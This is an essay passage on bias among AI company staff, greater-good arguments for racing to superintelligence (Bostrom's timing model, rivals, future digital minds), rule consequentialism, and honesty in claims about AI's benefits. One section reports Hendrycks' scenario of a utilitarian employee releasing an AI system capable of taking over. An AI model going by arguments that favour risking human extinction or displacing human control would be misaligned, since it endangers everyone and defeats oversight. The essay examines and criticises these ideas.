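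*Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* used a similar game with mainly biology and psychology students. They did not detectably cheat when only they and their partner gained, but cheating was more common when it also raised money for charity. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a review covering 10,923 participants, groups cheated more when this harmed nobody outside the group. People therefore seem more willing to bend the rules when someone else benefits, at least when they can't see a victim. But these players knew what they had rolled and lied about it, which is very different from misjudging the effects of a technology.

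Another popular idea is *moral licensing*, in which doing something good makes people feel entitled to do something bad. In a 2009 experiment, people who wrote about themselves using words such as "generous" later gave less to charity than people who used words such as "selfish". Irene Blanken and colleagues failed to replicate the finding in three attempts. Other researchers have since estimated that the average effect is small, and perhaps zero, after allowing for unpublished studies. Given this evidence, it would be unwise to use moral licensing to explain anyone's conduct at an AI company.

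The evidence that having a side biases people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a noble cause does. But a noble cause could still bias people by giving them a side. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that people engage in motivated reasoning mostly when a belief is important to their identity. An employee who thinks of herself as helping to cure diseases may find doubts about AI harder to accept than a colleague who took the job for the salary.

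### Why are AI experts more optimistic?

Many people at AI companies have money, status and identity tied up in AI's success. Sincerely believing in its benefits may also help them persuade others. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment in which people became more confident in their own test performance after learning that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. Greater confidence then made them more persuasive. An executive who has to convince investors is in much the same situation.

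These incentives favor belief in large effects, whether good or bad. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI may eradicate most diseases within ten years, but also that it may eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five. Although the second prediction is alarming, both imply that Anthropic's products are extremely powerful.

Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* cites an April 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have positive effects on society, compared with 17% of the American public. The experts had written or presented papers at AI conferences. They could be more optimistic because they know more, because optimists are more likely to enter the field, or because they benefit from AI.

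If people who build AI are more optimistic about it than the public because they know more, people with nothing to gain should also become more optimistic as they learn about it. Researchers could test this by having both critics and supporters of AI teach a random sample of the public about the technology, then comparing the sample's optimism with that of people who had no lessons.

If self-selection explains AI researchers' optimism, they should already be more optimistic than their classmates before they choose the field. A survey that followed students for several years could test this.

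If interest explains it, people's opinions should follow their stake. Two engineers who joined the same company a year apart may do the same work but own shares worth very different amounts. If the richer one is reliably more optimistic, knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers could also compare applicants whom a company only just hired with those it only just rejected, since both groups wanted to work there. (The people it hired would also learn more about AI, so this comparison couldn't separate interest from knowledge.)

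In a 2023 survey of 232 American scientists, those who were more concerned than excited about generative AI in daily life outnumbered those who were more excited by nearly three to one. This may not count against the knowledge explanation, because most scientists aren't AI specialists and the question was different from Pew's. The scientists may also have a stake of their own, since public research money seems to be moving to AI at the expense of other fields, according to Schneier on Security.

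In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people judge risks, cites research showing that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion. The experiments with randomly assigned sides make it likely that working for an AI company shifts people's views somewhat. They can't show how much of Pew's gap this explains, and none of these tests would show whether the experts are right.

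### Good employees, bad decisions

A company's judgment can be worse than that of the people in it. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay about AI companies, describes a hypothetical one that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. In purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, so it should take the gamble. The essay describes several ways the company could end up doing so even if every employee would rather lose the market share.

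The simplest mechanism is selection. Suppose 1,000 engineers estimate the risk, and their estimates vary widely but average the correct 10%. If only those who put it below 2% will take the job, everyone in the office will sincerely believe the risk is tiny and hear the same from every colleague, even if none of them reasoned badly.

Dissent can also be risky and seem pointless. An employee who refuses to work on a product may lose her position to someone who will do it, so the product comes out anyway. If all the employees refused together, they might stop it, but each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. Dividing up the work can also hide a danger. If recognizing a risk requires three facts, and three teams each know only one, nobody sees the problem. All of this can happen without any executive planning it, because the companies that work this way may be the ones that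 survive competition.

A commenter who works at OpenAI guessed which of these mechanisms operate there. They thought selection was "very real", because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join, and others leave under stress. They thought hidden information was probably not a major factor, and that people were rarely fired for caring about such risks, with one possible and complicated exception. But they said safety work got much more support if it also improved the product or prevented an embarrassing failure. This is one person's impression of one company, though it fits the selection argument better than the idea of a conspiracy.

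Another commenter observed that employees at several AI companies believe their own company would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. Some of them must be wrong, since two rivals can't each be more responsible than the other.

### Critics have motives too

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, Boston University faculty and students with differing views on AI, argue that incentives also distort the judgement of AI's critics. Writers, artists and academics may lose income and the status that comes with having rare skills. In their social circles, condemning AI can signal moral seriousness, and defending it can provoke attacks.

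Kumar and colleagues give the environment as one example. They estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with about 14 tonnes for everything an average American does. They say that critics mostly accept figures like these but present them misleadingly, for instance by saying a query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search without adding that both amounts are tiny. Data centers had also existed for decades before many people objected to them, which suggests to Kumar and colleagues that AI's opponents adopted the issue because it was useful.

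Kumar and colleagues' evidence about motives is indirect. Critics may have begun to object because data centers were growing quickly, which would be reasonable. The paper also says that the International Energy Agency expects AI applications to prevent three to four times the emissions that data centers cause, but the agency presented those savings only as a possibility. This may be an ordinary slip, but it is the kind of mistake Kumar and colleagues warn about.

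They concede that people with a stake often know things that others don't. A translator may be biased against AI translation and still be the first to notice that it gets the dosage on a medicine label wrong. An AI engineer who is biased in favor of a new model may still understand better than anyone else what it can do.

### What a motive can show

A motive to believe a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. Waymo had a strong motive to publish flattering crash figures, but researchers funded by insurers found almost the same reduction in injury crashes as Waymo had reported.

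A motive makes a person's word less informative. Suppose someone initially thinks an AI product has a 50% chance of doing more good than harm. A neutral assessor praises 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones, so her praise should raise that probability to 80%. A salesman praises 95% of good products and 90% of bad ones, so his praise should raise it only to about 51%. His praise is almost no evidence that the product is good, but it doesn't make the product any more likely to be bad. Any crash data or trial results he offers still need checking on their merits.

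### Which safeguards work?

Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it. Spamann reminded some of the law students to answer as neutral observers, but this made no detectable difference. In earlier research by Babcock and colleagues, people who had learned about the bias expected to see it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves.

Making people consider the weaknesses in their own case works better. In the lawsuit experiment, 23 other pairs had to list those weaknesses before guessing the award. The gap between the two sides fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. Babcock and colleagues concluded that the bias had disappeared. With so few pairs, though, the true gap could plausibly have been anything from zero to about $17,000, so the safer conclusion is that the bias shrank.

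Hearing the other side may not be enough to correct bias. After an hour of debate, the debaters in Schwardmann's study could list more arguments for their opponents' side, but they were about as biased as before. An AI company would therefore probably learn more by asking the team behind a product to write the best case against releasing it than by inviting a critic to give a talk.

Having to answer to other people can also help. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. A review board that a company announces after it has tested a product may therefore come too late. More careful thought doesn't always improve judgment, though. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant information.

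A company can apply the same idea about timing by deciding before a trial which results would count as failure, even though it can't hide from its engineers which product they work on, as the experimenters hid the students' sides. Some evidence that this matters comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers generally did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over those years, but the difference suggests that some of the early successes depended on choosing the outcome afterwards. An advance commitment gives less protection if the company can quietly drop it.

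Outside forecasts have a mixed record. Roger Buehler and colleagues found in 1994 that people underestimate how long their own projects will take, but not how long other people's will. The experienced judges at the debating tournaments correctly predicted that debaters would persuade themselves of their assigned side. But outsiders can be less accurate than insiders. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with excellent records put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, while AI specialists put it at 8.6%. Both estimates were far too low, since AI reached that standard in July 2025. It makes sense to collect both kinds of forecast and track their accuracy.

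The best-supported way to counter willful ignorance is to give people the information without waiting for them to ask. Vu warns in *Combatting willful ignorance* that moralizing may make people feel threatened and so more inclined to avoid the information, though researchers still need to test this properly. Leib, who studies ethical decision-making, suggests making the harm caused by a group's lies more prominent. An AI company could follow this advice by sending every product team a monthly count of the people its product had harmed, broken down by group and without moral commentary.

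## How strong are the greater-good arguments for building AI?

An employee can correct her view of a product by looking at a monthly count of the people it has harmed, but the count doesn't show whether the company was right to build it. People who want AI companies to keep building despite serious risks mostly rely on four arguments: delay leads to deaths, someone else will build advanced AI anyway, it is better for careful people to lead, and future minds could be so happy and so numerous that creating them justifies great risk.

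### Delay costs lives

The most careful version of the greater-good argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is better known for warning about AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended would soon cure most of what kills them, including old age. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to the usual Russian roulette.

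In his simplest calculation, the average person alive today has 40 years left, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

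This compares launching now with never launching, but the more realistic choice is whether to launch now or wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that having advanced AI a year earlier would prevent 30 million deaths, about half of all deaths in a year. That is 0.37% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If a year's delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points, it would therefore prevent more deaths among people now alive, on average, than it would allow.

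Whether a year's delay could achieve this depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which means trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A year's delay would only have to reduce a 10% risk to about 9.6%. But on these figures, someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% should oppose the delay, since even eliminating the risk wouldn't make up for the deaths.

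Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the risk is small because an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. This argument seems weak, because a very intelligent system could in principle pursue almost any goal. His other reason, that people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side, is better, but it assumes that somebody has aligned those AIs.

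The break-even point also depends on what people gain from AI and on who counts:

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive; AI prevents all 62 million deaths a year | 0.76 points |
| People now alive; AI prevents 30 million | 0.37 points |
| The same, but each person saved gains only 10 years | 0.09 points |
| Everyone who might ever live | Less than 0.0000001 points |

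The third row matters if AI cures diseases but doesn't reverse aging. Most of the people it saved would then be old, while extinction would take 40 years of life from the average person.

The last row comes from *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even that delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction would lose all of it.

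Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches such a different result because it takes a *person-affecting* view, on which only the interests of existing people count. In the online discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that this view is correct. Someone can reject the view without caring about trillions of people in other galaxies. Giving equal weight to just one future person for each person now alive reduces the 0.37 points to 0.18.

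Even for people now alive, Bostrom's model probably makes waiting look too costly. His formula for the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. He sets m₀ at 1 in 40 to match the 40 years that people have left. But that would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people alive today are young and unlikely to die soon. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. With Bostrom's death rate, the formula recommends waiting about eight months. With the actual rate it recommends about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for the fact that people now alive will die faster as they age.

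The premise that most needs defending is that only superintelligence can save these lives. Bostrom accepts that if a narrower AI or ordinary medicine slowed aging, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before releasing it, because researchers can learn most about safety from the finished system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less scrupulous developers.

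Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The heart patient chooses the operation for himself, while a few companies would be choosing for eight billion people. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A defender of speed can reply that people who die during a delay never agreed to wait either. That is true, but it is a reason to let the public decide rather than the companies.

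Any limit on acceptable risk also has to cover the combined risk from successive AI models. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for AI's benefits. If companies took a separate 2% risk with each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

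The argument from delay is therefore still a reason not to put off advanced AI indefinitely, at least for people who care mainly about those now alive and expect AI to save a large share of them. It is a much weaker reason to skip a year of safety work.

### Someone else will build it anyway

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, contains two arguments, that refusing to build AI would not prevent it and that it matters who builds it.

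The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the first kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a person who contributes an imperceptible part of a harm is responsible for that part.

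Suppose that 2,000 engineers together bring advanced AI forward by a year, and that this adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of human extinction. That amounts to an expected 8.2 million deaths, or 4,100 per engineer. Under Glover's principle, an engineer can't excuse herself by saying that the company would hardly have noticed her absence. The principle applies to benefits too, so if getting AI a year earlier also saves 30 million people, her share is 15,000.

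The bandit example is less helpful when someone else would take the engineer's place. If her replacement would do the same work at the same speed, her refusal doesn't change when AI arrives. But perfect replacements are rare, since a company that loses its first choice usually gets someone a little slower or has to pay more. A well-known researcher who refuses may also influence others.

A whole company is even harder to replace. If it stopped, its rivals would probably continue, but with one fewer competitor to keep up with. If each company keeps going only because the others do, the claim that AI is inevitable is partly self-fulfilling. Fears about rivals can also be mistaken. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first, but the Germans turned out to be nowhere near building one.

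Even if no company can stop AI alone, governments or several companies together might slow it down. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also favors voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. A company can reasonably say that stopping alone would achieve little, but that isn't a reason to oppose rules that would also stop its rivals.

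### Better that careful people lead

Anthropic relies on the second half of Altman's reasoning. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company calls its strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

A careful company can lower the risk of extinction by joining the race to build superintelligence, even if it is far from safe itself. Suppose the risk is 20% if a reckless company builds superintelligence first and 15% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins and has a 10% chance of winning in the reckless company's place, it lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But if the extra competition makes everyone cut back on testing, and this adds one point to the risk, the careful company's joining raises the risk by half a point overall.

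Nobody knows the real numbers. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that competition can reward carelessness. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing played down a fault in the 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths, yet both are still huge companies. A careful company might have to copy its rivals to stay ahead of them. But a company with a lead could also use it to pause and work on safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, though he notes that leads are currently only a few months.

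Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he no longer accepted the bet. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI staff had not understood how much was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

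Two of his colleagues publicly agreed with much of this. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He is therefore unlikely to have exaggerated AI's power in order to raise the company's value, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that it would have to. He thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead.

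His resignation is therefore good evidence that some people inside the company sincerely believe the danger is real, but weak evidence that Anthropic has become careless. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that companies that believe they are building something this dangerous should stop racing. Anthropic's defenders would answer that the danger is why it matters who wins. That answer is only as good as the evidence that Anthropic would handle superintelligence much better than its rivals, and that its presence doesn't speed them up.

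### Should a worried person take the job?

The same question arises for each employee. Ben and Lawrence, in *Debate*, took randomly assigned sides on whether it is ethical to work for a company that advances AI's capabilities, assuming that such work risks extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Ben, who had to defend it, offered four possible justifications:

- The employee has a specific plan for preventing the disaster, even one with only a 10% chance of success.
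- She can limit the damage from inside, and resign publicly if the company does something especially bad.
- She is senior enough to use her position to tell the public how dangerous the work is.
- In a very dark situation, it may be better for a few people who oppose the disaster to hold some power. (Ben was reluctant to endorse this one, and thought that only a handful of people should act on it.)

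Lawrence replied that few people meet these conditions, though many think they do. High pay and status already attract too many applicants, safety research inside a company tends to turn into work on its products, and people who plan to use their influence later keep waiting for a better moment. He thought most of these people could do more good elsewhere, in independent research, testing or policy. Ben doubted that such jobs exist for most of them. The two agreed, from impression rather than a count, that perhaps fewer than ten of the thousands of people who had joined AI companies citing safety fit any of the four descriptions.

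A reader of the debate objected that both sides had left out the main argument for joining the most careful company, which is that a less careful one may win if everyone who worries about safety stays away. This is a serious omission, but the argument works best for people with rare skills. If a company already has plenty of good applicants, one more adds little to its lead.

Ben also suggested a test in which an employee publishes, before she starts, what would make her leave. Three outsiders then review her position every quarter, and she must resign if two of them think she should. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this or that a company would hire them if they did. The test seems well worth trying, because a promise made in advance makes it harder for an employee to change her limits later.

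### The happiness of future minds

The fourth argument assumes that AI systems could one day be conscious and far happier than people, that what matters is total well-being regardless of who has it, and that accepting a great risk to humanity is the best way to bring that well-being about.

Bostrom and fellow philosopher Carl Shulman defend something like the first premise in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds". They say total well-being could be much greater in a world full of digital minds that turn resources into happiness very efficiently. But they don't conclude that we should risk losing humanity to create such a world, and they discuss a compromise in which humans keep a small share of resources. The computer scientist Rich Sutton comes closer to the full argument. When he was asked about human extinction, he said it would be OK if people really were holding the universe back from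 being the best it could be.

The third premise is the weak one, because the possibility of enormous future happiness is normally a reason to wait. Bostrom's 2003 calculation implies that someone who wants a vast and happy future should wait millions of years for a small improvement in the odds of getting it. A badly aligned AI might also fill the universe with machines that feel nothing, or that suffer.

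One important exception appears in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), where Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, imagines that voters decide to keep humans in charge of AI. A utilitarian at an AI company might think this decision would forever prevent a much happier world run by AIs, and so release a system capable of taking over. Waiting would not help her, because she sees human control itself as the obstacle. Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies therefore endanger humanity even if none of them wants people to die out, and that the government may eventually need to block their influence.

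Total utilitarianism does imply this for someone confident enough about what the AI would do, but that doesn't show that many people at AI companies hold this view. Hendrycks says that a large fraction of people in AI development are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, though the evidence he gives doesn't include a survey of staff. He points to friendships, marriages and shared houses that connect Anthropic's leaders to the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He also cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI would be morally superior.

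The closest surveys cover people in the effective altruism movement rather than at AI companies. *What do staff at CEA believe?* reports that about a third of respondents at the Centre for Effective Altruism called themselves "very consequentialist". Many others leaned that way when choosing projects but not in daily life, and many said they were unsure which moral theory is right. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found only lukewarm support for making the long-term future the movement's main focus. If committed utilitarians are a minority even in this movement, they are probably a minority at AI companies too. The claim that they are influential there may still be right, since a few in senior positions could be enough.

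Members of the movement answered Hendrycks in a thread on its online forum called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality, the principle that everyone's well-being counts equally, because he dislikes its conclusions. Slave owners would have disliked them too. This is a fair warning about self-interest, since humans have an obvious stake in whether AIs may replace them. But a terrible conclusion can still be evidence against a theory, as it was in the case of the crowd with headaches.

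However, Hendrycks probably blames the wrong principle. Someone can believe that an AI's pain matters as much as a human's and still think it wrong to kill people to make room for happier beings. To reach the conclusion he fears, they must also believe that creating a happy mind makes up for destroying another and that no rights forbid the killing. Bostrom's person-affecting view, for example, is impartial between all existing people but gives no reason to replace them.

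Other commenters attacked the alternative that Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes. On his theory, an agent should maximize

S = Σ c × w

where w is each being's well-being and c is how much of the agent's own identity that being shares, such as memories, relationships and traits. An egoist sets c at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between, and divides the credit for each shared trait among all who have it.

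This explains why a mother may put her own child first, but *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* points out that it also implies she should save a stranger's child instead if that child resembles her more. Because identical copies split one person's moral weight, torturing a million copies of someone could be hardly worse than torturing one. By the illustrative numbers in Hendrycks's appendix, a person matters to herself about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does.

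These objections seem decisive against eigenism in its present form, but they don't defend the gamble that Hendrycks warns about. The problem isn't confined to utilitarians, either. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, finds that three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI endorse principles that could give human interests very low priority, although the books recommend more cautious policies.

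### Rules for people who might be wrong

All four arguments require someone at an AI company to estimate consequences and act on those estimates. Some writers think people in that position should follow fixed rules instead, because their estimates are likely to be biased in their own favor.

In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, suggested that evolution has made people sincerely believe that they should take power for everyone's good, and then use it for themselves. He argued that someone who knows this about herself should refuse to seize power even when it seems that her tribe would benefit. He allowed that killing one person to save five might be right for a mind that could be certain of the facts and could not be corrupted by power, but he denied that any human is in that position.

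Suppose that breaking a rule would do more good than harm in 1 case out of 100. An executive recognizes that case, but she also mistakes 5 of the other 99 for exceptions. When she feels sure that the end justifies the means, she is right only one time in six. If each mistake does as much harm as her one success does good, she will get better results by never breaking the rule.

Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, applies this kind of thinking to AI companies. William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and resigned after losing trust in its leaders. He proposes eight principles, which are roughly these:

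1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority you can for risky decisions.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. If you are racing, decide in advance what would make you stop.
4. Keep checking how close your rivals really are.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for a rival to win against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives, such as negotiation.
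7. Don't give power to people whom nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer keep to your principles. (He thinks the safest response is then usually to leave.)

For the second principle, he suggests that benefits might have to be ten times the harms, to allow for errors. In the earlier calculation, a company could then justify launching a year sooner to save 30 million people only if this added less than 0.037 percentage points to the risk of extinction, instead of 0.37.

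Saunders describes what can happen without such rules. A draft of OpenAI's safety framework did not cover whether the company would release a system it had itself rated a "Critical" danger. A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to. Saunders and several others argued for a firm commitment, and OpenAI adopted one. The executive's question is reasonable in theory, since anyone can imagine such a situation, but a company that leaves the exception open will have to judge it while under commercial pressure to release its own product.

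Consequentialists can reply that only good results justify rules like these, so keeping one is irrational when breaking it would clearly do more good. Saunders and Yudkowsky mostly accept that good results are what justify the rules. Saunders calls his approach *rule consequentialism*, which means choosing the rules that would lead to the best results if people in similar positions adopted them. But both would dispute that the executive in the example can clearly tell when breaking a rule would do more good, because she also felt sure in the five cases where she was wrong.

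The reply is stronger when the possible gain is enormous. If the executive's one real exception would do more than five times as much good as each of her mistakes does harm, breaking the rule does more good than harm on average. That is why the promise of ending death or filling galaxies with happy minds is such a strong challenge to ordinary rules. But when a mistake could mean extinction, the possible harm is enormous too, so a large possible gain isn't enough to justify breaking the rule.

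Rules can also be too cautious. Saunders openly fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, because extinction is irreversible. Deaths during a delay are irreversible too, though the survivors can end the delay if it turns out to be a mistake. The best rules may be ones that let outsiders decide when an exception is justified. They should also bind AI's opponents, because a campaigner who feels entitled to lie or sabotage a data center out of certainty that AI will kill everyone is trusting the same kind of private calculation.

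### Arguments that undercut each other

A company that says delay leads to more deaths assumes that its work makes advanced AI arrive sooner. If someone else would build it just as soon, the company saves nobody by hurrying. If the company takes credit for saving lives by speeding AI up, it must also take responsibility for the added risk. It can't dismiss that risk by saying it makes little difference to the timing without giving up most of the credit. Anyone who appeals to the happiness of countless future minds should be far more willing to wait than someone who cares only about people now alive, so the first and fourth arguments mostly conflict over how quickly to build AI.

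The second and third arguments fit together better. If rivals will go ahead regardless, and a careful company would handle superintelligence much more safely than they would, that company may do good by staying in the lead. This defense depends on facts about the rivals, how much the company's presence speeds them up, and whether it will use its lead to slow down when it matters. To commit itself to slowing down, the company can publish in advance the conditions under which it would stop and let an outsider decide whether they have been met.

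## What does honesty require of someone who claims that AI does good?

If a company publishes the conditions under which it would stop, outsiders can check whether it keeps its word. Few claims about AI's benefits come with anything similar, and doubters often call those claims lies. But people can be dishonest without lying, and even sincere people can mislead others.

Suppose a saleswoman tells a hospital that her company's AI interpreter helps patients understand their consent forms. She could be at fault in at least four ways:

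- *Lying*: she has seen tests in which patients understood less, and wants the hospital to believe the opposite.
- *Bullshit*: she has no idea whether the interpreter helps and doesn't care, as long as the hospital signs.
- *Sincere overclaiming*: she believes it helps everyone because a trial with Spanish speakers went well.
- *Misleading omission*: she says truthfully that more patients understood their forms overall, but not that far fewer Tigrinya speakers did.

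Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit" (1986) made "bullshit" a philosophical term. A bullshitter pays no attention to whether what he says is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it. What a bullshitter says may therefore turn out to be correct. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about his great and blessed country. The speaker wants the audience to think of him as a patriot and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history. An executive who talks about benefiting humanity mainly so that people will think well of him is doing much the same.

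Frankfurt thought people bullshit most when they have to talk about something they know too little about. Almost everyone knows too little about whether AI makes the world better, because nobody has measured its largest effects. Interviewers keep asking executives anyway, and the honest answer would often be that they don't know.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, seems to have sincerely overclaimed in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. He later admitted that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing. Sweden is still short of radiologists, and the AI in its breast screening trial worked alongside them. Patients would now be waiting longer for scans if medical schools had taken his advice.

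Someone who claims that AI does good isn't fully excused by sincerely believing it. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford held the owner guilty of their deaths because he had formed his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating, and would have held him just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. People with a stake in AI can fool themselves without noticing, so sincere belief is a poor defense for a company that could have tested its claim.

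The Turkish experiment with math students shows how a true claim can mislead. A company could print in a brochure that students with its chatbot did 48% better during practice than students with textbooks. Parents would conclude that the chatbot teaches math, although the same students did worse on the exam. Most omissions are harmless, but this one isn't, because the exam result would reverse the parents' conclusion.

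### The case against "AI for good"

By 2019, Facebook, Google and Microsoft were all marketing "AI for social good". VentureBeat (2019) complained that none of them had justified the word "good". Ben Green, then a doctoral student at Harvard, argued in *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019) that computer scientists relied on vague ideas of what is good or bad in society and rarely considered what kind of social change their algorithms would produce.

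Green compared their approach to a "greedy algorithm", a program that always takes whichever next step looks best. A hiker who only walks uphill may end up on a small hill next to a mountain. Similarly, a program that makes pretrial jailing decisions slightly fairer might help some defendants today but make it harder to persuade people that most defendants shouldn't be jailed before trial at all. This is a good reason to think ahead, but it doesn't show that small improvements are a mistake. If the larger reform has little chance of passing, defendants are better off with the small one.

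Two projects from the University of Southern California's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, which applies AI to social problems, show how little we can learn from the label. In one, a program chose which homeless young people to train as peer leaders, who encouraged their friends to use condoms and get tested for HIV. The researchers ran a trial with 713 young people in Los Angeles. Risky behavior fell significantly in the group whose leaders the program chose, but not in the group led by the most popular young people or the group with no leaders. The trial measured a change in people's lives, though it relied on participants' own reports and didn't count infections.

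The other project tried to predict whether a crime was gang-related. Its researchers tested the program against old police records, which shows how often its predictions matched police judgments, not whether it made anyone safer. If officers were too quick to label crimes in Black and Latino neighborhoods as gang-related, a program that reproduced their mistakes would score well. Green objected that the project ignored the role of race.

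Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, wants to abolish the label "AI for good". In *AI for Good*, an interview published before the 2026 AI summit in India, Birhane (2026) makes three main criticisms. First, the label shields companies, because they can point to their good projects when someone criticizes the rest of their business. Second, governments adopt AI and investors fund it because of promised benefits, with little discussion of whether there is evidence for them. Third, problems such as hunger need political will and negotiation, which no tool can supply.

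The charge about evidence is the strongest. Researchers and campaigners have spent years documenting AI's risks, and Birhane sensibly suggests demanding similar documentation of its benefits. The argument about politics is weaker, because a tool that can't end hunger might still help some farmers grow more food. Birhane also praises small, community-run projects that she says do excellent work without calling themselves "AI for good", but she doesn't name any or give their results. They may well be excellent, but a government that followed her advice would have to ask them for evidence too.

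### Ethics washing

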